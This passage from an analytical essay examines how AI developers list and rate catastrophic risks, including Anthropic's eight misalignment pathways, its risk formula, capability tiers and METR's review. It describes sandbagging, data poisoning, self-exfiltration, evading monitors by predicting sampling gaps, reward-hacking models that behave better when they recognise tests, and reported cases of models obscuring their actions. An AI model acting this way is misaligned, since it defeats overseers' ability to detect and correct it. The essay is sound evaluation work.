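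All of these filters set a minimum severity, but that minimum varies enormously. The OpenAI figures in the table come from the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, which the risk researcher Andrew Maynard quotes in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Text | Harm that counts as severe enough |
|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
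| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's February report | No figure; examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

OpenAI's 2025 minimum for financial damage was more than a hundred times California's. A high minimum directs attention to the worst outcomes, as a reader worried about tail risks would want. But a developer has to guess how severe a harm would be before studying it. An attack that looks likely to cause $5 billion in damage might spread to other systems and cause $500 billion, and a quick first estimate could easily miss that.

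Whether a risk meets the requirement that AI must add to it also depends on what the AI is compared with. The Forum gives a search engine as an example of an existing tool. If developers also counted their rivals' models as existing tools, each could conclude that its own model adds little risk, and a risk they created together might appear on nobody's list. Anthropic partly guards against this by assessing both the risk its own systems add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

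### Three test cases

Three invented harms show how the filters treat different kinds of risk:

- **A grid attack.** Criminals use a model to shut down a region's power for weeks, seriously harming 10 million people. Specialists know about the danger, and the chance is one in 10,000 per year.
- **An undescribed harm.** A model could cause a disaster in a way that nobody has yet thought of.
- **A slow harm.** A chatbot has 500 million users, and each year it draws one in 100,000 of them into delusions that need hospital treatment. That is 5,000 people a year, but never more than one at a time.

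| Filter | Grid attack | Undescribed harm | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's criteria | Could pass, but neither 2026 risk report has a chapter on cyberattacks | Fails until someone describes it | Probably fails |
| "Foreseeable and material" severe harm | Passes; OpenAI lists cyberattacks | Probably not foreseeable | Fails, as no single incident is large enough |
| Frontier Model Forum's features | Passes | Fails, as there is no known pathway | Probably fails on speed |
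| EU Code | Passes, as the Code names cyberattacks | Depends on the company's search | Could pass as a risk to public health |

The grid attack meets almost all of the developers' criteria, so a rare harm can still be listed if experts already discuss it. The main obstacle is Anthropic's comparison with history. A lack of past cases is weak evidence against a rare harm, so Anthropic's exception for cases where AI might change the historical pattern is essential. Biological weapons seem to need this exception, since biological attacks have been rare.

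Anthropic has left cyberattacks to other parts of the company, such as its threat intelligence team. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. The August report partly supports him. It has no threat model or rating for cyber risk, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, yet Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its misalignment rating.

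Developers' criteria for listing risks cannot pick up a harm that nobody has proposed, and they also tend to exclude one that someone has only begun to notice. If an engineer sees a model behave strangely and suspects that it could lead to something serious, there is not yet a detailed pathway, a historical comparison or a test. The concern would therefore fail most of the criteria when an investigation would be most useful. The EU Code handles such cases better because it requires signatories to consider incidents, which can reveal a problem while it is still small.

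Omitting the slow harm is the hardest choice to defend. The grid attack would seriously harm an average of 1,000 people a year (10 million × 1/10,000), while the slow harm affects 5,000, so the slow harm should rank first by expected damage alone. Anthropic's last criterion gives a reason to rank it lower, because a gradual harm leaves time to notice and respond. But that reason holds only if someone is measuring the harm, and one extra case per 100,000 users would be hard to distinguish from illness that would have happened anyway.

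Anthropic works on such harms elsewhere. Its February appendix assigns user delusions and self-harm to its Safeguards research, and its *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* describes a broader framework for harms outside the Responsible Scaling Policy. The risk reports also include one gradual process, in which a model repeatedly does safety research slightly badly, because the accumulated effect could contribute to a catastrophe. So developers can include gradual harms in these documents if they want to.

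### Orphan risks

Maynard uses the term "orphan risk" for a risk that matters to society but falls outside the lists of risks that companies actively manage. He compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He concludes that four things help a risk stay in a company's own framework: the company can measure it, it is severe, outsiders can audit how the company handles it, and managing it does not weaken the company's competitive position too much. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential".

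His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy, with levels from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it, saying that such risks did not fit a framework for preventing specified severe harms and that it would handle them through its usage policies and misuse investigations. In May 2026 much of the subject returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote in response to the new legal requirements.

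Maynard sees little evidence that the danger from persuasion had suddenly increased in the meantime. He thinks instead that regulators in California and the EU were starting to influence the list. While persuasion was off the list, OpenAI published no thresholds for its work on it and made no commitments in advance.

Most manipulation by AI is probably mild and spread across many conversations, but an extreme case could be disastrous, for example if it helped push two countries into a war. When OpenAI removed the persuasion category as a poor fit overall, it also removed the "critical" level meant for such extreme cases.

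The documents are good evidence of when OpenAI dropped and restored the category, since anyone can check the dates, but weaker evidence of why. To show that a company left a risk off its list because including it would hurt it competitively, Maynard would need to know what people inside the company were thinking, which is rarely clear from published frameworks. Google DeepMind also complicates this explanation, because it included harmful manipulation in its framework in September 2025. The EU Code had come out two months earlier, so the law may have influenced that decision too, but a company can clearly include manipulation in a voluntary framework. Four companies are also too few to show how common the pattern is.

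Maynard produced the paper partly with Fable 5, an Anthropic model. He spent two days giving it detailed feedback on several drafts, and estimates that this saved several weeks. He judged the result technically interesting but below the standard of a competent human researcher, so he spent three more days rewriting it without the model. The rewritten version is a preprint. Anthropic is one of the four companies compared, so the passages about it are worth checking against the original documents, although nothing suggests that using the model biased the paper in Anthropic's favour.

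Maynard proposes defining risk as a threat to something people value, which would include harms that are hard to measure. This would help registers capture slow harms, but a definition this broad could also produce a very long list.

### The case for a short list

Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks gives it more robust safeguards and analyses than spreading its effort over many. It also expects some of these safeguards to work against other risks. For example, monitoring for sabotage might catch unlisted kinds of misbehaviour.

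Analyzing a single risk in detail takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage alone took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). At that pace, one team would need ten years to cover twenty threats. Staff time also limits day-to-day monitoring. In February, automated monitoring of staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, flagged roughly 10,000 items a week. After more automated filtering, a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

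A long list can also make the largest risks easy to miss. A board that spends two hours on a register with 200 entries has 36 seconds for each. If four of those entries describe risks that could kill millions of people, the board would do better to spend half an hour on each of the four and skip the rest. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes safety frameworks as an extra layer for the most extreme risks, on top of the broader policies many developers already have.

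These are good reasons to write detailed chapters on only a few risks, but much weaker reasons to name only a few. A developer could quickly add one line for each risk it rejected, giving the reason and the evidence that would change its mind. Anthropic's appendix mentions several other subjects, including child safety, political bias, effects on jobs and cyberattacks, but doesn't give the criterion each one failed, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would reconsider a risk if the evidence changed.

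### Eight pathways, and whether there is a ninth

The same problem arises within a single threat in Anthropic's list of misalignment pathways. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it is working towards something its developer or a reasonable person would object to. The February and August reports use nearly the same eight pathways, and the table gives the February labels for frequency and complexity.

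| Pathway | What the model would do | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do safety research slightly badly, many times over | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage of research | Tamper with a few important experiments or insert costly bugs | Low | High |
| Code backdoors | Leave security holes that later models can use | Low | High |
| Data poisoning | Corrupt the data used to train later models | Moderate | Moderate |
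| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to an outside server and keep running | Low | High |
| Rogue internal deployment | Run unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | High |
| Sabotage at other developers | Undermine research at other well-resourced AI companies | Varied | Varied |
| Sabotage in governments | Distort decisions within major governments | High | Moderate |

Six of the eight risks on Anthropic's list would occur mainly inside the company. Anthropic expects a substantial share of the risk to arise there because its own staff are likely to be the first to give models the most powerful access. The list covers banks, hospitals and power companies less fully, though they also use these models.

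In August, Anthropic described the eight pathways and also argued that the risk from any other pathway is low (Claim 7 in a longer breakdown of misalignment risk). The company says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could find. For each of the eight, it argues that the harm is unlikely to happen, or that staff would detect or limit it in time.

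Some of the evidence also applies to pathways that nobody has listed. A model that has no hidden goals and is poor at acting in secret would probably fail at any scheme that needs a long series of subtle steps. In February, Anthropic relied on this reasoning most for complex pathways, where a model has many chances to make a mistake, and for frequent ones, where people have many chances to notice. It acknowledged that specific monitoring matters more for pathways that are neither complex nor frequent.

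None of the listed pathways is labelled both low frequency and low complexity, which would describe a catastrophe that needs only one or two simple actions. For example, a model with wide permissions might use a single command to switch off a safety filter for every customer shortly before somebody tries to build a weapon. Omitting this kind of pathway matters most because Anthropic's general evidence would give the least protection against it.

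The weaker part of Anthropic's case is that it couldn't think of any other pathways. How strongly this supports its list depends on how good the search was. Suppose that before the search there was a 50% chance that a serious ninth pathway existed. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a pathway, finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists to about 17%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to about 44%. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how often its searches succeed.

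Developers could estimate how many pathways they have missed by having two teams make lists separately. If each team found eight pathways and four appeared on both lists, a standard calculation gives an estimated total of 16 (8 × 8 ÷ 4). The teams would have found 12 between them, leaving about four undiscovered. People with similar training tend to think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. One of the teams should therefore come from outside the company. Other fields also use structured scenario methods to look for missing risks.

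Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 for a different reason. He thinks the eight pathways are reasonable examples, but that ruling them out does not rule out everything else. He compares them to a "held-out test set", which is a set of examples that a developer keeps out of a model's training to measure how it handles something new. If Anthropic had designed its safeguards without considering the eight pathways, and the safeguards stopped all of them, that would be decent evidence that they would stop a ninth. But Anthropic knew the list and worked on those particular dangers, so stopping them is much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop one it had not foreseen.

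The list also influences where Anthropic looks. Its monitors search for contributions to the eight pathways and for more general signs such as deception, deliberate sabotage and attempts to avoid observation. Searching for the general signs could reveal an unlisted pathway. Mowshowitz would also have the monitor flag anything it cannot explain, which seems an easy improvement if staff have time to look at some of the results.

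Anthropic has narrowed its definition of the threat in one respect. The February report included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as a possible cause of sabotage. The April report on Claude Mythos Preview excluded honest mistakes and intentional misuse from the threat model, and the August report also leaves out honest mistakes. This simplifies the argument, because evidence about a model's goals is little help in judging how careless it is. But a careless model can also cause a catastrophe, and that harm would fall outside all eight pathways and not count against Claim 7. Mowshowitz thinks the events at OpenAI that led to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mostly involved incidental harm of this sort, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

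## How likelihood and severity are rated

After listing a harm, a developer has to judge how likely it is and how bad it would be. The developer can use a grid of scores, words such as "very low", levels of model ability, or probabilities. The choice matters more for rare disasters than for everyday risks, because the same disaster can rank first under one method and last under another.

### Likelihood-by-severity matrices

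A risk matrix is a grid, often five by five, with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An analyst rates each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiplies the two ratings, and the organisation deals with the risks that score highest first. This format is common in ordinary company registers, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their ratings this way.

| Score | Likelihood per year | Deaths |
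|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | None |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | 1 to 9 |
| 3 | 5% to 10% | 10 to 99 |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | 100 to 999 |
| 5 | Above 50% | 1,000 or more |

Suppose that risk A has a 20% chance per year of killing 50 people, and risk B has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing a million. Multiplying the likelihood and severity ratings gives A a score of 4 × 3 = 12 and B a score of 1 × 5 = 5, so the organisation would deal with A first. But B has the higher expected death toll, at 100 people per year (1/10,000 × 1,000,000) compared with 10 for A (20% × 50).

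The error comes from the wide ranges at the ends of the scales. The lowest likelihood score covers everything from 1% down to almost zero, and the highest severity score everything from 1,000 deaths to human extinction. A tail risk gets both of these scores. A disaster with the same 1-in-10,000 chance as B that killed only 1,000 people would also score 5, although its expected death toll is a thousand times smaller.

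*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst harms are also the rarest, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A register that lists both everyday accidents and possible catastrophes will usually have this negative correlation.

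Cox also argued that scores are a poor guide to spending. If a new safeguard halved the chance of B, it would save 50 lives in an average year, five times as many as removing A. But B's score would still be 5, so the register would show no improvement. He argued, too, that analysts can't score severity objectively when the outcome is uncertain. If an attack has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, one analyst might score the most likely outcome as 1, while another might score the average of 1,000 deaths as 5.

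Using scales on which each step is a tenfold change, and adding the scores instead of multiplying them, solves part of this. If likelihood runs from 0 for one in a million to 6 for near certainty, and severity runs from 0 for one death to 6 for a million, then A scores 5 + 2 = 7 to the nearest step and B scores 2 + 6 = 8. B now correctly ranks above A, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The analyst still has to decide whether the chance of B is one in 10,000 or one in a million, which is hard for a harm with no history.

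### Ratings in words

A rating such as "very low" has no lower limit, like the bottom row of a matrix, and it also lacks that row's 1% upper limit. Anthropic explained the phrase "very low but not negligible" in its pilot report on sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the explanation, which was that the models posed no "significant risk" of acting on their own in ways that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. Both "significant risk" and "contribute significantly" would still need to be defined.

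Anthropic's February 2026 report gives slightly more detail by describing two cases. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people heavily reviewed everything they did, the company would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do, it would be "highly plausible". Claude Opus 4.6 was between these cases. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, but not fully reliably, and Anthropic used it both with and without human operators. The two cases show which facts influence the rating, but not how it changes as a model moves from one case towards the other.

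In April, Anthropic made its label a little more informative by rating the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Mowshowitz, reviewing the 186-page August report, points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low", though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz considers "very low" misleading and leans towards "medium". Without definitions, a reader can't tell whether their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of two or a thousand. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low", which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

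Defining likelihood terms would help, but the usual definitions are too coarse for tail risks. Intelligence Community Directive 203, a standard that American intelligence analysts follow, assigns a probability range to each term. Its lowest category, "almost no chance" or "remote", means 1% to 5%, so a yearly chance of one in 10,000 falls below the scale.

This matters for decisions as well as for comparing reports. Anthropic concluded in February that, with risks this low, its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test requires at least a rough estimate of the expected harm. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of it means an average of 10 deaths a year, while a one-in-a-thousand chance means 10,000. Benefits large enough to justify the lower risk might not justify the higher one.

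Anthropic (2026) says on its policy web page that risk reports "quantify risk", which overstates what they currently do. Describing risk in words is defensible, because a precise figure with no good basis can mislead people more than a vague phrase. A wide range, such as "between one in a million and one in a thousand per year", would avoid both problems.

### Capability tiers

The table shortens the wording of the tiers that OpenAI uses for cyberattacks and loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework.

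| Tier | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model gives help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods | The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | It removes obstacles that stop small organisations from attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including checks of its written reasoning |
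| 3 | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems; or, given only a goal, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

Every entry describes an ability, so a tier leaves out the other parts of a threat model, such as the number of likely attackers. Suppose two models are in Tier 3 for cyberattacks, and one user in 100,000 would like to attack a power grid. If the first model is open to 1,000 users, it probably has no such user (the expected number is 0.01), but if the second is open to 100 million, it has about 1,000.

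The top tier is also open-ended, like the top severity score in a matrix. A model that could shut down one city's power supply and a model that could shut down a continent's might both be in Tier 3.

The loss-of-control tiers are also hard to assign from test results. A model belongs in Tier 2 partly because it can reliably evade detection in tests, so the better it fits the description, the less its test results prove. OpenAI can partly address this by telling a model to hide something and checking whether it succeeds. But a model could fail on purpose to conceal this ability, and it would then look like a Tier 1 model.

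OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. This is a good rule for tail risks, because putting a model in too high a tier adds some expense and inconvenience, while putting it in too low a tier could leave a very dangerous model with weak safeguards.

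Developers have good reasons to prefer tiers to probabilities. They can test a model's abilities before release, but the chance of an attack depends on criminals, governments and defenders whom they can't observe. Two experts who disagree widely about the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic may still agree on whether a model solved a virology problem. A tier also leads directly to a decision, because the developer can prepare the safeguards for the next tier in advance. Companies probably also find it easier to publish a tier than a probability that their product will help kill a million people.

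Anthropic says in the July edition of its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For known weapons, for instance, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, a standard that refers to likelihood without giving a number.

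The threshold for automated AI research illustrates how hard these boundaries are to measure. A model passes it in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

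In Anthropic's example of the doubling, better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, so twice the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A developer that waited to observe this would learn about it only after much of the acceleration had happened, so the words "or expects" in the threshold are important. Anthropic admitted that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

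Mowshowitz still takes thresholds seriously but no longer expects developers to apply them literally. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to rewrite the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that falls below a threshold. He worries that Anthropic's revised threshold for new biological weapons now covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts, so a model that made such weapons easier to build in some other way might not cross it.

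### Working back from a risk tolerance

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a developer instead decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out what level of ability would produce it. A risk threshold, as the paper uses the term, is a limit on the risk itself, much like the risk tolerance in a register. For example, a developer might state that the chance of cybercriminals using its model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

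Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that developers set risk thresholds like this, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds have a sounder basis, but that developers can't yet estimate risk reliably enough to use them directly. Campos and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 with SaferAI's register, which also derives how strong the safeguards must be.

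Suppose, for illustration, that a developer tolerates a 0.1% chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Experts think that 20 groups a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack, and that the filters will let 5% of them through. On average, one group a year gets the model's full help (20 × 5%). To stay within the tolerance, that group must have no more than a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The capability threshold is the test score at which the experts think the model's help would raise that chance above 0.1%. If better filters let through only 0.5% of the groups, an average of one group every ten years would get full help, and the developer could set the threshold at the score that corresponds to a 1% chance of success.

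If 200 groups are trying rather than 20, the original threshold is ten times too lenient. A tier defined only by abilities would not reveal this. Every tier depends on assumptions about attackers and safeguards, even if the developer hasn't written them down, because without them there is no reason to put the boundary in any particular place. Deriving the tier from a risk tolerance lets outsiders dispute those assumptions and helps the developer see which thresholds to move when new information arrives, though it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate.

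Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose the risk tolerance. That seems right for harms that would mostly fall on people who have no dealings with the developer.

### Probabilities

A developer that estimates the probability of a risk can compare a rare disaster with a common accident, check whether the risk is within a set tolerance, and see how much a safeguard helps. Risk B would be first in a register that ranked risks by probability times deaths. Other industries model the steps that would lead to a disaster, so they can estimate its probability even if it has never happened.

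A single figure hides how uncertain the estimate is, and for tail risks this usually makes the risk look too small. Suppose the experts think the yearly chance of B is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one in 10,000, but the average, which determines expected deaths, is about one in 2,000. The expected toll is therefore about 505 people a year rather than 100. Nearly all of it comes from the more pessimistic estimate, so a register that records only the midpoint would leave out most of the risk.

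### The formula in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August report is structured like a probability calculation but uses words instead of numbers. It came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The chapter on misalignment assesses Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

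Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations, after subtracting the harm that its safeguards prevent. Because the definition covers single computations as well as visible actions, secret scheming counts even when the model's answer looks harmless. The total has three parts:

**Total risk = covered risk + risk from other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment**

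Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and does harm through one of the report's eight pathways. Engineered misalignment is the kind that a person or an AI model creates on purpose, for example by poisoning training data. Anthropic then divides covered risk into three kinds of misalignment, each with its own probability (P), expected harm if it exists (H), and share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent (U):

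**Covered risk = (P₁ × H₁ × U₁) + (P₂ × H₂ × U₂) + (P₃ × H₃ × U₃)**

The first kind of misalignment is known, meaning Anthropic has reason to think it exists. The other two are unknown and severe enough that they could contribute to one of the eight pathways. One, pervasive misalignment, appears across a broad range of situations, so it should show up in training or tests. The other, context-dependent misalignment, appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

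| Kind of misalignment | P: probability | H: harm if it exists | U: share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known | High, as Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| 2. Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| 3. Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

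The formula is true by definition, as Mowshowitz says, and he doubts that anyone could measure its terms. It is still useful to a critic because it shows which rating each claim supports. For example, Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment existed and nobody had noticed it, the safeguards would probably not be preventing its harm either. This means Anthropic has to estimate U₂ for a world in which detection has already failed, and can't base it on how well the safeguards normally work.

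The formula also limits the overall rating, because a sum of risks is at least as large as its largest part. Anthropic rates both the risk from other pathways (Claim 7) and the risk from engineered misalignment (Claim 8) as low. On its arguments alone, it rates covered risk as very low, but it says it chose "low" out of caution because recent events had increased its uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that if "low" means the same thing throughout, Claim 8 already rules out "very low" for the total.

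Claim 1 does not appear in the formula, but it affects most of the terms. In it, Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate them and limit their harm. Its evidence is that the models are bad at complex reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing the right moments to misbehave.

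The other claims use this one in different ways:

- **Claims 2, 3 and 4.** Anthropic has found no sign of hidden, severe misalignment in its models. That is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it.
- **Claim 5.** A misaligned model would need many attempts to do serious harm through Anthropic's internal systems, and monitoring would probably catch at least one of them. This works only if the model can't avoid the monitored places.
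- **Claim 6.** Safeguards might still limit the harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered, which is even harder to believe of a model that can deceive the people running them.

The argument about repeated attempts depends most directly on Claim 1. One of Anthropic's monitors reads 25% of the exchanges in which its main coding tools might take an important action. If a model made ten suspicious moves at random, the chance that all ten would fall outside the sample is about 6% (0.75^10). But Anthropic says that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. If a model did this and made its suspicious moves only in those gaps, the monitor might read none of them, however many it made.

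Some invented numbers show how much the risk estimate could depend on Claim 1. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, unknown pervasive misalignment has a 0.1% probability and the safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. If Claim 1 is false, the figures are 2% and 90%. The risk is then 60 times larger, because the probability is 20 times higher and the unprevented share is three times higher. Even a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false makes the average risk about four times what it would be if the claim were certain (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60). About three quarters of that average risk comes from the 5% chance that Anthropic is wrong about its models' ability to hide things, so estimating every other term carefully would make little difference to the result.

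Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 did, and that it may be underestimating covert abilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so as models improve. In April, Anthropic reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. This evidence is mixed, because the models were evidently willing to hide things but failed to avoid discovery in those cases, and nobody knows how many other attempts succeeded.

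### METR's review of the automated research chapter

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also argued that the model couldn't automate other dangerous fields, because automation will probably come to AI research first. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

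The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40% would have chosen it, and so would someone who put it at one in a million. METR also thought 16 respondents were too few, but a larger survey with the same options would not have helped much, because even if everyone had chosen the lowest answer, their true estimates could still have averaged 40%.

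At first, five of the 16 participants gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR read only summaries of these conversations. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had therefore treated a missing answer as a "no", which METR (2026) considered a significant issue in its original review.

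The survey's wording may have shifted answers in the same direction. Staff were told in the introduction that their answers were a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher level of safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR was sceptical of such surveys in general because of its own research on how AI affects programmers' productivity. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Those programmers overestimated AI, whereas the concern about Anthropic's survey is that staff underestimated it. The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it doesn't show in which direction Anthropic's staff were wrong.

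METR had two other objections that would remain even with a perfect survey. First, Anthropic ruled out only full automation of AI research, but progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. Second, Anthropic had mostly assumed that AI research will become automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

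METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this view on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The record of public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release.

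Anthropic responded to the drafts by planning a correction about the missing answer, and METR removed that criticism from an updated version of its review. METR kept its objections to the survey's options, the focus on full automation and the missing argument about other fields. The terms of the review allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it didn't do so and made no redactions. METR still wants future agreements to leave out the general veto.

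METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", using neutral wording, and collecting other kinds of evidence. The August report includes evidence of this kind from CoBench, which tests how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had met and solved in their own work. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This is more informative than an answer of "<50%" because readers can track the gap between the two scores. Somebody still has to judge whether 85% is the right threshold, and a model that scores 70% could speed up research a great deal.

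### How many clean tests a low rate needs

Developers often support a low rating by reporting that a model passed all its tests. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record. For small p, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

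After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 failure-free trials, and for one in a million it needs about three million. If a single failure occurs in n trials, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Developers can run automated tests tens of thousands of times, but not studies of people. Anthropic's two-day trial of how much Claude helps people plan a biological attack, for example, would be too expensive to repeat 30,000 times.

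Even a failure rate below one in 10,000 may be too high. If people used a model ten million times a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Most failures would do no serious harm, but the developer would have to know what fraction could lead to a catastrophe, which the test doesn't measure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 test questions and runs each 100 times, for 30,000 trials. If the model nearly always handles a question safely again after doing so once, the developer has learned about only 300 situations. The upper bound is then about 1%, a hundred times higher than if all 30,000 trials were independent.

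The trials must resemble real use, which is a harder condition to meet. An attacker keeps looking for a question that works rather than choosing at random from a developer's test set. Models also increasingly recognise tests. In an experiment described in the August report, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores. According to Mowshowitz, this version cheated significantly less on one programming task when the instructions presented it as a test for cheating. Its reasoning often stated that the testers wanted it not to cheat. Thirty thousand clean trials of that kind would show that the model behaves well when it knows it is being tested, but its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could be far higher.

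Splitting a catastrophe into steps reduces the number of tests needed to estimate its probability. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. A developer would need three million trials without a failure to show this by testing the whole system, but only about 300 for each safeguard, or 900 in total. This calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. If one attack gets past all three, the true rate is closer to one in 100, and all 900 tests could still have found no failures.

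## Treatment plans and the risk that remains after them

After rating a risk, a developer has to decide what to do about it. A full treatment plan specifies an action, an owner and a deadline, as well as the evidence that will show whether the action worked and the person who accepts the remaining risk.

In the invented power grid entry, the residual risk was 0.2% a year and the developer's tolerance was 0.1%. The developer could respond in four ways:

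- **Avoid.** It withdraws the model. This removes the risk from that model, though the criminals may switch to a rival's.
- **Reduce.** It retrains the filter to block 95% of harmful requests instead of 90%. On the entry's simple assumptions, this halves the residual risk.
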